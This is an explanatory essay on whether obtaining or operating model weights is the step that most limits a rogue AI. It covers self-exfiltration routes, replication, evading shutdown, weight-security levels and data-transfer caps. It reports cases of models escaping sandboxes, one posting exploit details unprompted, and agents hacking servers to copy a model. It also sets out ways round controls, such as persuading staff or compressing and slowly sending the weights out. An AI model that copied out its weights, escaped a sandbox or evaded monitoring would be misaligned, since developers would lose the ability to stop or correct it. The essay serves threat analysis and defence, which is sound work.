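# Obtaining or operating model weights: which step limits rogue AI

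## What does an AI need to run outside human control?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts without permission in a way its developer or operator cannot reliably stop. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the most studied way to go rogue has two steps. First, the AI gets a copy of its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, onto a computer its developer does not control. It then keeps that copy running, which requires finding and paying for hardware and evading the people who want to shut it down.

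How hard it is to obtain the weights depends on the model. Some companies guard their weights on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. Researchers disagree about whether obtaining the weights or operating them is the binding step, the one that most limits an AI's chance of running outside human control.

### Weights, hardware and harness

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment (a "token") at a time. During training, the developer adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the predictions are good. The finished numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model, without needing the training data, the months of computing or the developer's cooperation. Copying the file leaves the original in place.

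The weight files are large. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). According to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion numbers, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. 问舟 also warns that a model anyone can download is far from a model anyone can run at home.

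The reason is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. For every token, the chips multiply their input by the weights, and to do this at a useful speed they need the weights in fast memory close by. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all of them available. The previous version, Kimi K3, is the same size. For that version, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, on which the model barely fits, or at least sixteen of the older B200s. Smaller models need much less hardware. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion weights, runs on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip several years old.

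A running model only turns text into text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that feeds it information, runs its commands and keeps it working in a loop. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set up copies of a model on other machines. A full copy consisted of the weights, the inference software and the harness. The agents also passed on the prompt, the written instructions that had started them off. Weights do not change while an agent works, and its plan and findings so far are stored in a log that the harness keeps, so a copy of the weights alone has no memory of what the first model was doing.

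### The three computers behind an agent

The Redwood Research essay *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* argues that an AI agent nearly always involves three machines, though people often speak of "the machine the AI is running on" as if there were one. According to Redwood, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems in check, confusion about AI escape often starts with mixing up the three.

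| Computer | What it does | What the agent's commands can reach there |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Holds the weights and runs the model | Nothing directly: it takes in text and returns text |
| Harness server | Keeps the agent's log, calls the model, passes on its commands | Normally nothing |
| Execution server (the sandbox) | Carries out the commands and code the model writes | Whatever the sandbox allows |

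Suppose an employee asks an agent to fix a bug. The harness server puts the request and some background into a prompt and sends it to the inference server. The model's reply is text containing a command, such as one to open a file, which the harness extracts. This is the natural place for a safety check, and the harness may use a second, weaker model to check whether the command looks acceptable. If it does, the harness sends the command to the sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the agent's commands, and adds the result to the log. The loop then repeats, perhaps hundreds of times.

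So the agent acts on one machine while its weights are on another. Redwood Research gives the example of a Claude agent working on someone's laptop. Inference for Claude, Anthropic's model family, happens in the company's data centre, but every command the agent issues takes effect on the laptop. If it tried to break into the data centre from there, it would have "no advantages over any other external hacker".

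The harness and the sandbox sometimes share a machine. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design that put both in one container, a walled-off portion of a computer. Code written by Claude ran in the same container as the access tokens for other services, so an attacker who gave Claude a malicious instruction only had to get it to read its own surroundings to obtain them. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where sandboxed code could not reach them. A breakout in the first design would have exposed the tokens but not the model weights, because the harness called a model that ran elsewhere.

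A model can break out of its sandbox without reaching its own weights. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to try to escape a locked-down sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox could reach only a few approved services, but the model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and it sent the message. It then posted details of the exploit on several public websites without being asked. According to a footnote, the weights were on a separate system with much stronger protection, and the model showed no ability to reach them or any other internal system. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, but it follows from the layout, because internet access from the sandbox doesn't provide a route to the inference server.

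The separation is a design choice, and companies sometimes give it up. An agent that does research on AI models may need a model's weights on its own execution server to retrain or inspect the model. If that model is the agent's own, its commands can already reach the file, but it would still have to send several terabytes to an outside machine without being stopped. Agents that write software for the company have a less direct route, since people may install their code on the harness or inference servers. The network isolation between the parts can also fail. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test got past their isolation and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure.

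### Who takes the weights, and where the copy runs

A closed model's weights stay on servers its developer controls or contracts for. Customers send text and get text back. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are closed. An open-weight model's weights are published by its developer for anyone to download, as Moonshot does with Kimi. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the Kimi K3 licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that Moonshot avoids the term "open source". This distinction hardly matters for a rogue AI, because a licence imposes legal conditions but does not technically prevent a download.

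Closed weights can get out in two ways. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to a computer its developer does not control. In weight theft, employees, spies or outside hackers take them. Both may put the same file on the same kind of server, but a thief usually wants to control the model, and an AI under a thief's control is not yet rogue.

The term "rogue deployment" comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an earlier essay by the same writer as the three-computer account. There it means any running copy of a model without the developer's safety measures, including a stolen model in a thief's data centre. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines the term more narrowly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This definition excludes the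 thief's copy, because the thief knows about it. From here on, the term has METR's meaning, which fits the question of human control better.

A rogue deployment can be external, on outside hardware, or internal, on the developer's own. An internal deployment needs no exfiltration. An agent with access to its own weights and some spare chips could start an unmonitored copy, which by the essay's estimate might take about twenty lines of code. Limits on outbound data don't prevent this, but the developer knows where the hardware is and can turn off the power.

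Finally, replication is when an AI sets up a working copy of a model and its harness on another machine. A replica is not necessarily rogue, since engineers could ask an AI to make one, and researchers do so in tests.

### The usual sequence of steps

Evaluators have been writing down what an AI would have to do for several years. An early METR document, *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, lists making money, turning the money into computing power, and installing "its own weights and scaffolding on new systems", scaffolding being another word for the harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the same abilities, treats getting hold of the weights as a task in its own right. It names four abilities: obtaining weights, replicating onto computers, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human hands for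 long periods. Split a little more finely, these make six steps:

1. Obtain the weights.
2. Obtain hardware that can run them.
3. Start the model, with its inference software and harness.
4. Pay for the hardware, month after month.
5. Avoid shutdown.
6. Make further copies, so that the loss of one machine does not end the matter.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. An agent sending its weights elsewhere needs a server ready to receive them, so the second step may have to come first. An AI that breaks into other people's computers can skip the fourth step as long as nobody notices. The list covers only whether an attempt could succeed. It leaves out how likely a model is to make one (its propensity), which Air and colleagues also set aside.

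Alder and Birch are two hypothetical models of equal skill, each about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alder is closed and Birch is open-weight. Both work as coding agents in sandboxes with internet access, and both, for whatever reason, set out to run outside human control.

Alder's sandbox doesn't contain its weights. To get them, it has to find a path to the inference server through its developer's network, or get altered code installed there, and then move terabytes out past people whose job is to notice. If it can't do that, it has to wait for a human to steal them. Birch's weights are public, so it can fetch them with an ordinary download command. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent worked out that the model it was meant to copy was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. But if Birch's operator has given it extra training in private,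 the public file won't include that training.

Both models need roughly eight B300 chips for the second step, operating the weights, whether they rent the chips or break into machines that have them. Size matters more than openness at this step, because a small open-weight model that fits on one chip could run on far more machines than either.

Birch is also easier to start than Alder, though the difference is smaller here. Makers of inference software compete to support popular open-weight models, and vLLM could run Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, with a published command to start it. That took substantial engineering beforehand, because Kimi K3 departs from the standard design in several ways that each change what the software has to do. If Alder's design is unusual too, its weights will not run on unmodified public software. Alder would have to take its developer's inference code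 along with the weights, or write its own.

Alder and Birch would have the same bills, but Alder would probably find it harder to avoid shutdown. A copy of Alder on any outside server is evidence of a break-in, so its developer has good reason to hunt for it and to ask cloud companies and the police for help. A copy of Birch on a rented server looks like the copies that thousands of customers run lawfully. Investigators would have to go by its behaviour, because the presence of the file is not evidence of wrongdoing, and Birch's developer cannot recall what it has published.

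By the sixth step, Alder's weights sit on a machine that its own commands can reach, so it can now send them on to the next machine much as Birch can. Air and colleagues found that a finished copy had no outside dependencies, because it carried the full weights and did its own inference. Their experiment also shows how much depends on where the weights start. Four of the six closed models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, broke into a server and left a working model behind at least once. That model was the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files the researchers had placed on the first machine because the closed models had no access to their own weights.

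## What would make getting the weights the binding step?

Jan Leike argued for guarding the weights above all in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). At the time, Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Evaluators had started testing models for many dangerous skills, including replication, hacking, persuasion and help with bioweapons. For the risk that an AI pursues goals its developer never intended, Leike thought the key question was whether the model could get its own weights out.

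### Leike's argument

The reasoning has four parts:

- While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it.
- Once the weights are on someone else's server, the developer probably can't get them back.
- Replication skills matter only after the weights have left.
- Those skills are probably easier than getting the weights out.

Leike uses "control" to mean the ability to take a model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. A developer with that ability can limit further harm even if it notices trouble late. If the model runs elsewhere, the developer has to contact whoever owns the server, and the owner may not answer. A model on the developer's own servers is usually under the developer's control, but not always, because a rogue deployment can be internal.

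Leike thinks exfiltration is probably irreversible because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. That seems right about the file, but a developer that shuts down every running copy has stopped the AI for the time being, even if a backup survives. Irreversibility is a reason to care a lot about losing the weights, but it isn't evidence of how hard they are to take.

If replication skills matter only after the weights have left the developer's control, a developer with good security has a reason to worry less about those skills. That reason doesn't apply to open-weight models, which Leike describes as "already exfiltrated with their release".

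Only the last claim compares the difficulty of the two steps. Leike's evidence is that far more people can do the tasks involved in replication than could steal a model from an AI company. The escaped model also wouldn't need to be good at AI research. It would only need to be able to install and debug stolen or open-source inference code.

The head count is less convincing for large models. Many people can rent a server and install software on it, but far fewer could get a rack of scarce chips and keep it for months, with no legal identity, while a company and the police look for them. Goedecke (2026), in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, guesses that Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty B300 chips. Few data centres could host it, and somebody would notice a hijacked one because millions of dollars of hardware would be tied up. Counting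 people also measures what people find hard, which may differ from what an AI finds hard. An AI might be excellent at finding software flaws, which few people can do, but poor at opening a bank account, which almost anyone can do.

### Necessary is not the same as binding

An AI needs its weights to run a copy of itself elsewhere, but that alone doesn't make obtaining them the binding step, since running the copy also takes electricity, which isn't considered the binding step.

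A simple way to find the binding step is to multiply the chances of the separate steps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for cyberattacks and biological attacks, where an attacker has to get through several stages in order. With three steps, the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the chance of passing that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. With this definition the product is exact, and the steps don't need to be independent.

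Making step i certain raises pᵢ to 1. If the other chances stay the same, this multiplies the total chance by 1/pᵢ, which is the most that improving the step can do. The binding step is therefore the one with the lowest chance of success. The table applies this to Alder, the closed model, and Birch, the open-weight one, using only invented numbers.

| | Alder (closed) | Birch (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
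| Obtains the weights | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gets a copy running | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Keeps it running for a year | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole sequence** | **0.0024** | **0.24** |
| Whole sequence if the weights were free | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Whole sequence if upkeep never failed | 0.008 | 0.8 |

Free weights would multiply Alder's chance by 100, while perfect upkeep would multiply it by only 3.3. Birch already has free weights, so only its operating skill is left to improve. Perfect upkeep would also multiply Birch's chance by 3.3, but that would add 56 percentage points, compared with about half a point for Alder.

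Anterola and colleagues find a similar pattern in biology, where even extensive AI help with planning an attack may barely raise the chance of success while the physical stages stay hard. They consider this reassurance temporary because AI tools and laboratory automation are already lowering the physical barriers. Weak security at Alder's developer would change the table in the same way, because getting the weights stops being the binding step once they are easy enough to take.

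Whether obtaining the weights looks like the binding step depends on how we divide up the work of operating them. If we split a year of upkeep into twelve months and give each a 0.9 chance of going well, no single month looks like much of an obstacle, but the chance of getting through all twelve is only 0.28. To compare obtaining the weights with operating them, we have to combine all the operating work, which gives a chance of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. On these numbers, obtaining the weights is the binding step for Alder as long as its chance of getting them is below 0.24.

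Real numbers for Alder's column would be hard to get, and a forecaster would have few or no past cases to count. The milestone method starts an AI agent from a prepared state at each stage, measures how often it passes, and combines the results. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that this method underestimates the true success rate on many real-world tasks. Anterola and colleagues don't put numbers on the stages of a biological attack, because there are no past successes to check an estimate against.

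### Obtaining once, surviving every month

The product treats each step as a single attempt. But an AI can try repeatedly to obtain its weights and needs to succeed only once, whereas it has to keep paying for hardware and avoiding shutdown for as long as it runs, and the longer it runs, the more chances it has to fail.

Suppose Alder has a 0.01 chance of getting the weights in one attempt, and many copies of it are at work inside the company. After 28 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded passes 0.24, and operating the weights becomes the binding step even for Alder. After 100 attempts, the chance is 0.63. Assuming independence favors Alder, because a developer that catches one attempt will probably fix the hole or withdraw the model. But if nobody notices the failures, Alder can keep trying, and a low success rate per attempt offers little protection.

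Upkeep goes the other way. At 0.9 a month, a copy's chance of surviving falls from 28% for one year to 8% for two.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found a similar pattern in how AI agents fail at long tasks. He used METR's tests on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, which METR ranked by how long they take a person. The results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person roughly as well as they fitted METR's own curve. Under this rule, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

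The models in that data are now old, and Ord leaves open whether the rule holds for other kinds of task. The rule is also based on human working time rather than months on a server, so applying it to survival is only an analogy. Two of Ord's observations suggest that a constant failure rate may be too pessimistic about the AI's chances. First, people's success fell more slowly with task length than the rule predicts, perhaps because they recover better from mistakes, and a copy that could do the same would also last longer. Second, mixing groups with different failure rates gives a slower decline overall. If some copies are better hidden than others, the badly hidden ones are found first and the remaining copies are safer on average.

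The answer also depends heavily on how much progress a failure destroys. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) compare an agent that returns to the beginning after every failure with one that keeps each milestone it has passed. With two steps, each with a 1% chance of success per try, and twenty tries in total, an agent that starts over has about a 0.2% chance of finishing, while one that keeps its progress has about a 1.7% chance.

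Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure affects how much safety tests can show. In one of their examples, an agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, those results support a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 169 tries if every failure resets the agent, but only for up to 10 if it keeps its progress.

Once a closed model's weights have been stolen, a shutdown doesn't force the AI to get past its developer's security again, as long as one backup survives and someone or something can start it. Leike's point about irreversibility then means, more precisely, that the developer's security has to stop every theft, because it can't control a copy that has already been stolen.

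### When copies make more copies

Any single copy with a constant monthly risk of failure will eventually fail, so whether the AI lasts depends on whether its copies multiply faster than people shut them down. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) models self-copying software such as Code Red as a branching process, in which each copy makes a random number of new copies. The same model works for copies of an AI.

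In a simple version, each copy has probability *a* of leaving two successors and otherwise leaves none. The two successors could be the original, still running, and one new copy.

At *a* = 0.4, each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, so each generation is smaller than the last. A thousand copies would shrink to about one after thirty generations. Every lineage eventually dies out, and starting more of them only delays when the last one does.

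At *a* = 0.6 the average is 1.2, so the population tends to grow. A lineage can still die early, because its first copy may fail before it reproduces. Let *q* be the chance that a lineage eventually dies out. Either the first copy leaves nothing, or it leaves two successors and both of their lineages die out:

q = (1 − a) + a × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = (1 − a)/a, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. At *a* = 0.6, that probability is two thirds, so a third of starts persist. When *a* is 0.5 or less, the smaller solution is 1 and extinction is certain.

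With ten starts, the AI disappears only if all ten lineages die out. The probability of that is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one persists. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, describe the same calculation for a disease arriving in a new population. They also point out that an outbreak can persist without overwhelming the resources for controlling it. A lasting AI population could likewise stay small. Leike suggests that an escaped model that can't keep up with newer ones might settle into a niche where it earns enough to cover its cloud bills, for example through crime.

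The branching model changes which step is binding. Below the threshold of 0.5, publishing the weights makes no lasting difference because Birch dies out as surely as Alder, so operating skill is binding for both. Above the threshold, the number of starts matters a great deal. Birch can start from any machine that can download and run it, while Alder has to wait for a theft, so obtaining the weights can again become the binding step for Alder.

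The product model can't capture the effects of small improvements near the threshold. If *a* rises from 0.49 to 0.55, the chance that at least one of ten lineages persists rises from zero to 87%.

These figures assume that the lineages succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The copies would share habits and weaknesses, so one new detection rule or software fix might stop all of them. If all ten lineages always succeeded or failed together, the 98% would fall to 33%, the same as for a single start.

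Cooperation could have the opposite effect. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model a population of rogue agents that work together to hack into new computers. A larger population can search more possibilities, so its joint attempts are more likely to succeed. In one illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to replace their losses, so the population shrinks. With the same agents and only a weak benefit from cooperation, a population larger than about 463 would grow. More starts could then rescue a model whose copies would die out on their own.

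Crawley and Tanaka chose those numbers for illustration and don't know whether any real population is near such a threshold. They also assume that the share of agents lost in each period doesn't rise as the population grows. I expect a large population to be easier to notice, which would make growth harder. Still, a test on a handful of copies can't rule out growth in a much larger group.

### One skill for both steps

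The same hacking skill may help an AI take its weights and then find machines to run on. In the product model, Alder's 0.3 for upkeep must be the probability for a model that has already beaten its developer's security. Such a model is probably also good at breaking into less guarded servers, so 0.3 may be too low for Alder even if it is right for Birch, which hasn't beaten such security. Leike makes the related point that tighter security makes escape harder, but the models that still get out will be more capable and do more harm.

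Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which both steps succeed when one hidden factor is present and fail when it is absent. If the factor is present 10% of the time, separate tests show a 10% success rate for each step. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the true chance of passing both steps is 10%. Separate tests can therefore badly understate the risk if the tester ignores factors the steps share.

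Shared skill also makes a successful hack elsewhere some evidence that a model could take its weights, but the hack is very little evidence that it did. In *But have the weights left the server*, a July 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter saw no reason to believe that OpenAI had suffered a breach of its model weights, and called a request based on that worry a non-sequitur. Another thought it plausible that current AIs are at least capable of exfiltrating themselves, which could be true even if no breach occurred.

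If better hacking doubles the chance of success at each step, the total risk quadruples, and it makes little sense to attribute the increase to one step. A developer still has reason to consider the steps separately, because it can secure its own network but not everyone else's servers.

### Closing one route leaves the others

Leike lists three ways for a model to get out, any one of which is enough. It could persuade an employee to take the weights, trick one into taking them, or exploit flaws in the systems that run the model. Anterola and colleagues handle alternatives like these by multiplying the chances that each route fails, then subtracting the result from 1.

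Suppose Alder's 0.01 consists of a 0.006 chance through hacking, 0.003 through persuasion and 0.001 through trickery. Blocking hacking completely would leave about 0.004, a reduction of only 60%, or less if the AI then put more effort into the other two routes.

Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team and later co-wrote the replication experiment with Air, thinks persuasion may be harder to defend against than hacking. In the 2024 interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, he told Filan that many defences, such as watching for odd behaviour on the network and making sure no single employee can take the weights, work against both thieves and escaping models. A human spy would struggle to recruit several colleagues, but a very persuasive AI might manage it. Ladish thought that cutting a system off from outside networks could hold back even a somewhat superhuman hacker,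 but he knew of no equivalent defence against persuasion.

Human thieves can also take advantage of the model's own abilities. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes two ways this could happen. The model could move its weights to a less secure machine, where attackers can steal them more easily, or attackers could find a way to make the model send them the weights.

Goedecke suggests a route that would also solve the hardware problem. If an AI got its weights published as a strong open-weight model, other people would have a reason to spend millions of dollars running it. Alder would then be in Birch's position. The copies would start out under their hosts' control, so publication alone wouldn't make them rogue, but Alder would no longer need to find its first chips by itself.

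Some routes don't require obtaining the weights, for example when an AI misuses its access from inside the developer's own systems. The risk from these routes is in addition to the 0.0024 in Alder's column.

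## How hard is it to take the weights of a closed model?

Alder's 0.01 chance of getting its weights was invented. The real chance would depend on how its developer guards the weights and on who is trying to take them, because an employee, a foreign intelligence service and Alder itself would face different obstacles.

### The barriers around the file

Few people at an AI company need to copy a model, because software can let them run it, test it or train it further without giving them the file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, gives this as one reason why weights are easier to protect than other AI secrets. Several AI companies now refer to the security scale from that study. Weights also take up terabytes, while a model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it.

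The machines that hold the weights should be on a separate part of the network that staff laptops and agents' sandboxes can't reach directly. This protects only the copies stored there, so the company has to know where every copy is. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

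Companies also limit which staff can use those machines. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could be secure only if the company cut the number of authorised people to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A narrow interface makes a cut less disruptive, because it lets researchers run experiments on the model and get back results but not the weights.

Encryption scrambles the weights so that a copy is useless without the key. It protects them on a disk or moving between machines, but the chips have to calculate with the unscrambled numbers, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect a model while it runs. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that keeps the data scrambled until they reach a protected area of the processor, which even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big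 step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use.

Requiring several people to approve access protects against a single dishonest employee. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights needed authorisation from two people. Suppose one in a hundred authorised employees would misuse their access. The chance that both people in a random pair would do so is one in ten thousand. But if people approve their colleagues' requests out of habit, without examining them, the risk goes back up to nearly one in a hundred.

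### What a cap on outgoing data can do

All these controls are meant to keep an intruder away from the weights. A cap on outgoing data can still slow the theft once the intruder has reached them, because the file is so large. Anthropic introduced such a cap in 2025, as one of more than a hundred security controls.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the machines that hold them can send out at most 100 gigabytes a day. If the thief can use the whole allowance, moving the file takes

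2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 days

The delay helps only if somebody is watching for the transfer. If the security team has a chance *d* of noticing it on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance that it goes unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − d)ᵀ. The table uses invented values of *d*.

| | Sent per day | Days needed | Daily chance of notice | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, full allowance | 100 GB | 20 | 10% | 12% |
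| File compressed to a quarter | 100 GB | 5 | 10% | 59% |
| Whole file, a twentieth of the allowance | 5 GB | 400 | 0.5% | 13% |

Compressing the weights helps the thief a lot but makes the model somewhat worse. Transferring them slowly helps only if it makes the theft much harder to detect, and by the end of a 400-day transfer the developer will probably have a better model.

A lower cap would be safer, but the company also has to send answers to its customers. English text takes about four bytes per token, so 100 gigabytes is 25 billion tokens, enough for 2.5 million people who each receive 10,000 tokens a day. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to set a separate cap for each group of machines or exempt its customers' answers. An exemption leaves a wide channel open, so the company has to check that only answers go through it. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued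 so heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, and others ineffective and very disruptive.

Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected them to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after "otherwise significantly" compromising its systems.

A cap also covers only the network connections it controls. It doesn't stop a person from carrying a storage device out of the building or protect a second copy on a less guarded machine. Someone with the authority to raise the limit could raise it for a thief. The cap also has no effect on an internal rogue deployment.

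### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its scale from interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of obtaining weights, including bribery and physical break-ins as well as hacking, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five groups of attackers. RAND defined each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop, then listed the measures a company would need at each level, including all those required at lower levels.

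| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
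| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 is large. By RAND's definition, SL4 should stop the kind of operation that the leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant for the handful of targets that such a state cares about most, and the weights of the best AI models could well be among them.

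SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore be well protected against opportunistic criminals but poorly protected against a disgruntled engineer. RAND also warns that strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another.

The experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some necessary equipment didn't exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first version of a detailed standard, and the think tank IFP has published a proposal by members of the RAND team for a national effort to reach SL5.

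### What the companies say they meet

Anthropic's 2025 measures belong to its ASL-3 standard, which is mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The policy in force at the time excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, as well as insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary safety rules, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that plausibly drives a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that all developers at this threshold have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research and log all critical AI development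 work, but it doesn't promise SL4. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some commitments make sense to Anthropic only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended S-1, a filing for investors, that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's own recommendation is that a developer in this position should now have roughly SL4 security.

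Google DeepMind's standard sounds lower than Anthropic's but has a similar aim. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) introduced a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop those attackers, but Google's new level still doesn't cover states. In the previous version, Google reserved its highest standard, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

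OpenAI's comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it alongside the other two. OpenAI doesn't appear to have rated its own security on RAND's scale, so outsiders can't easily tell which thieves it expects to stop.

All three companies set these standards for themselves, and a written standard is weak evidence about what would happen in an attack. RAND wants companies at SL3 to pay an elite outside team to try to break in, with access to the system's design and code. At SL4, it wants the team to try to steal the weights.

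### An insider

An employee who works with the weights is already past most of the barriers, because they know where the copies are, have a working login and can walk out of the building. RAND's experts largely agreed that insiders were a major risk. Two-person approval, narrow interfaces and the employee's fear of losing their job or going to prison help most, and an employee who gets caught doesn't usually get a second try.

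In the most recent public case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the organisation's earlier work to the techniques behind AI models and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A data cap wouldn't prevent this, because a microphone can pick up an idea without anyone having to transfer terabytes of weights. Stolen techniques could help a competitor train a similar model, which takes a lot of time and hardware, but they wouldn't give a rogue AI a copy of its own weights.

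### An outside group or a state

Outsiders must first break into the company, and even then they may not reach the systems that hold the weights. Also in October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

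This outcome fits a network where the office systems are separate from the weights. It doesn't show how strong the separation is, because there is no sign that Cathedral's agents seriously tried to take the weights. Both October accounts also rely on the companies' own statements about what the intruders didn't reach.

A state has many more options than a startup. It can combine hacking with bribery, pressure on suppliers and physical access, and keep trying for years without worrying about the police. RAND judged that eight of its 38 routes were probably out of reach for anyone less capable than the leading state groups. It also judged that ordinary commercial products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

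No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret and the model under its own control, so a theft by a state may add less to the risk of rogue AI than a theft by a careless criminal.

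### The model itself

Alder already operates inside the company, where thousands of copies may be running at any time. Some may be writing code that people will install on protected machines, and Alder does not risk prison. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident showed that models can escape an isolated test environment and reach internal systems.

In other ways Alder is worse off than an employee. It can't carry a storage device out of the building. Its commands pass through a harness that can record and check every one, which no company could do with its engineers' thoughts and conversations. Where access requires two people, Alder has to fool or persuade both. And if the developer catches one copy, it can restrict all the others the same day.

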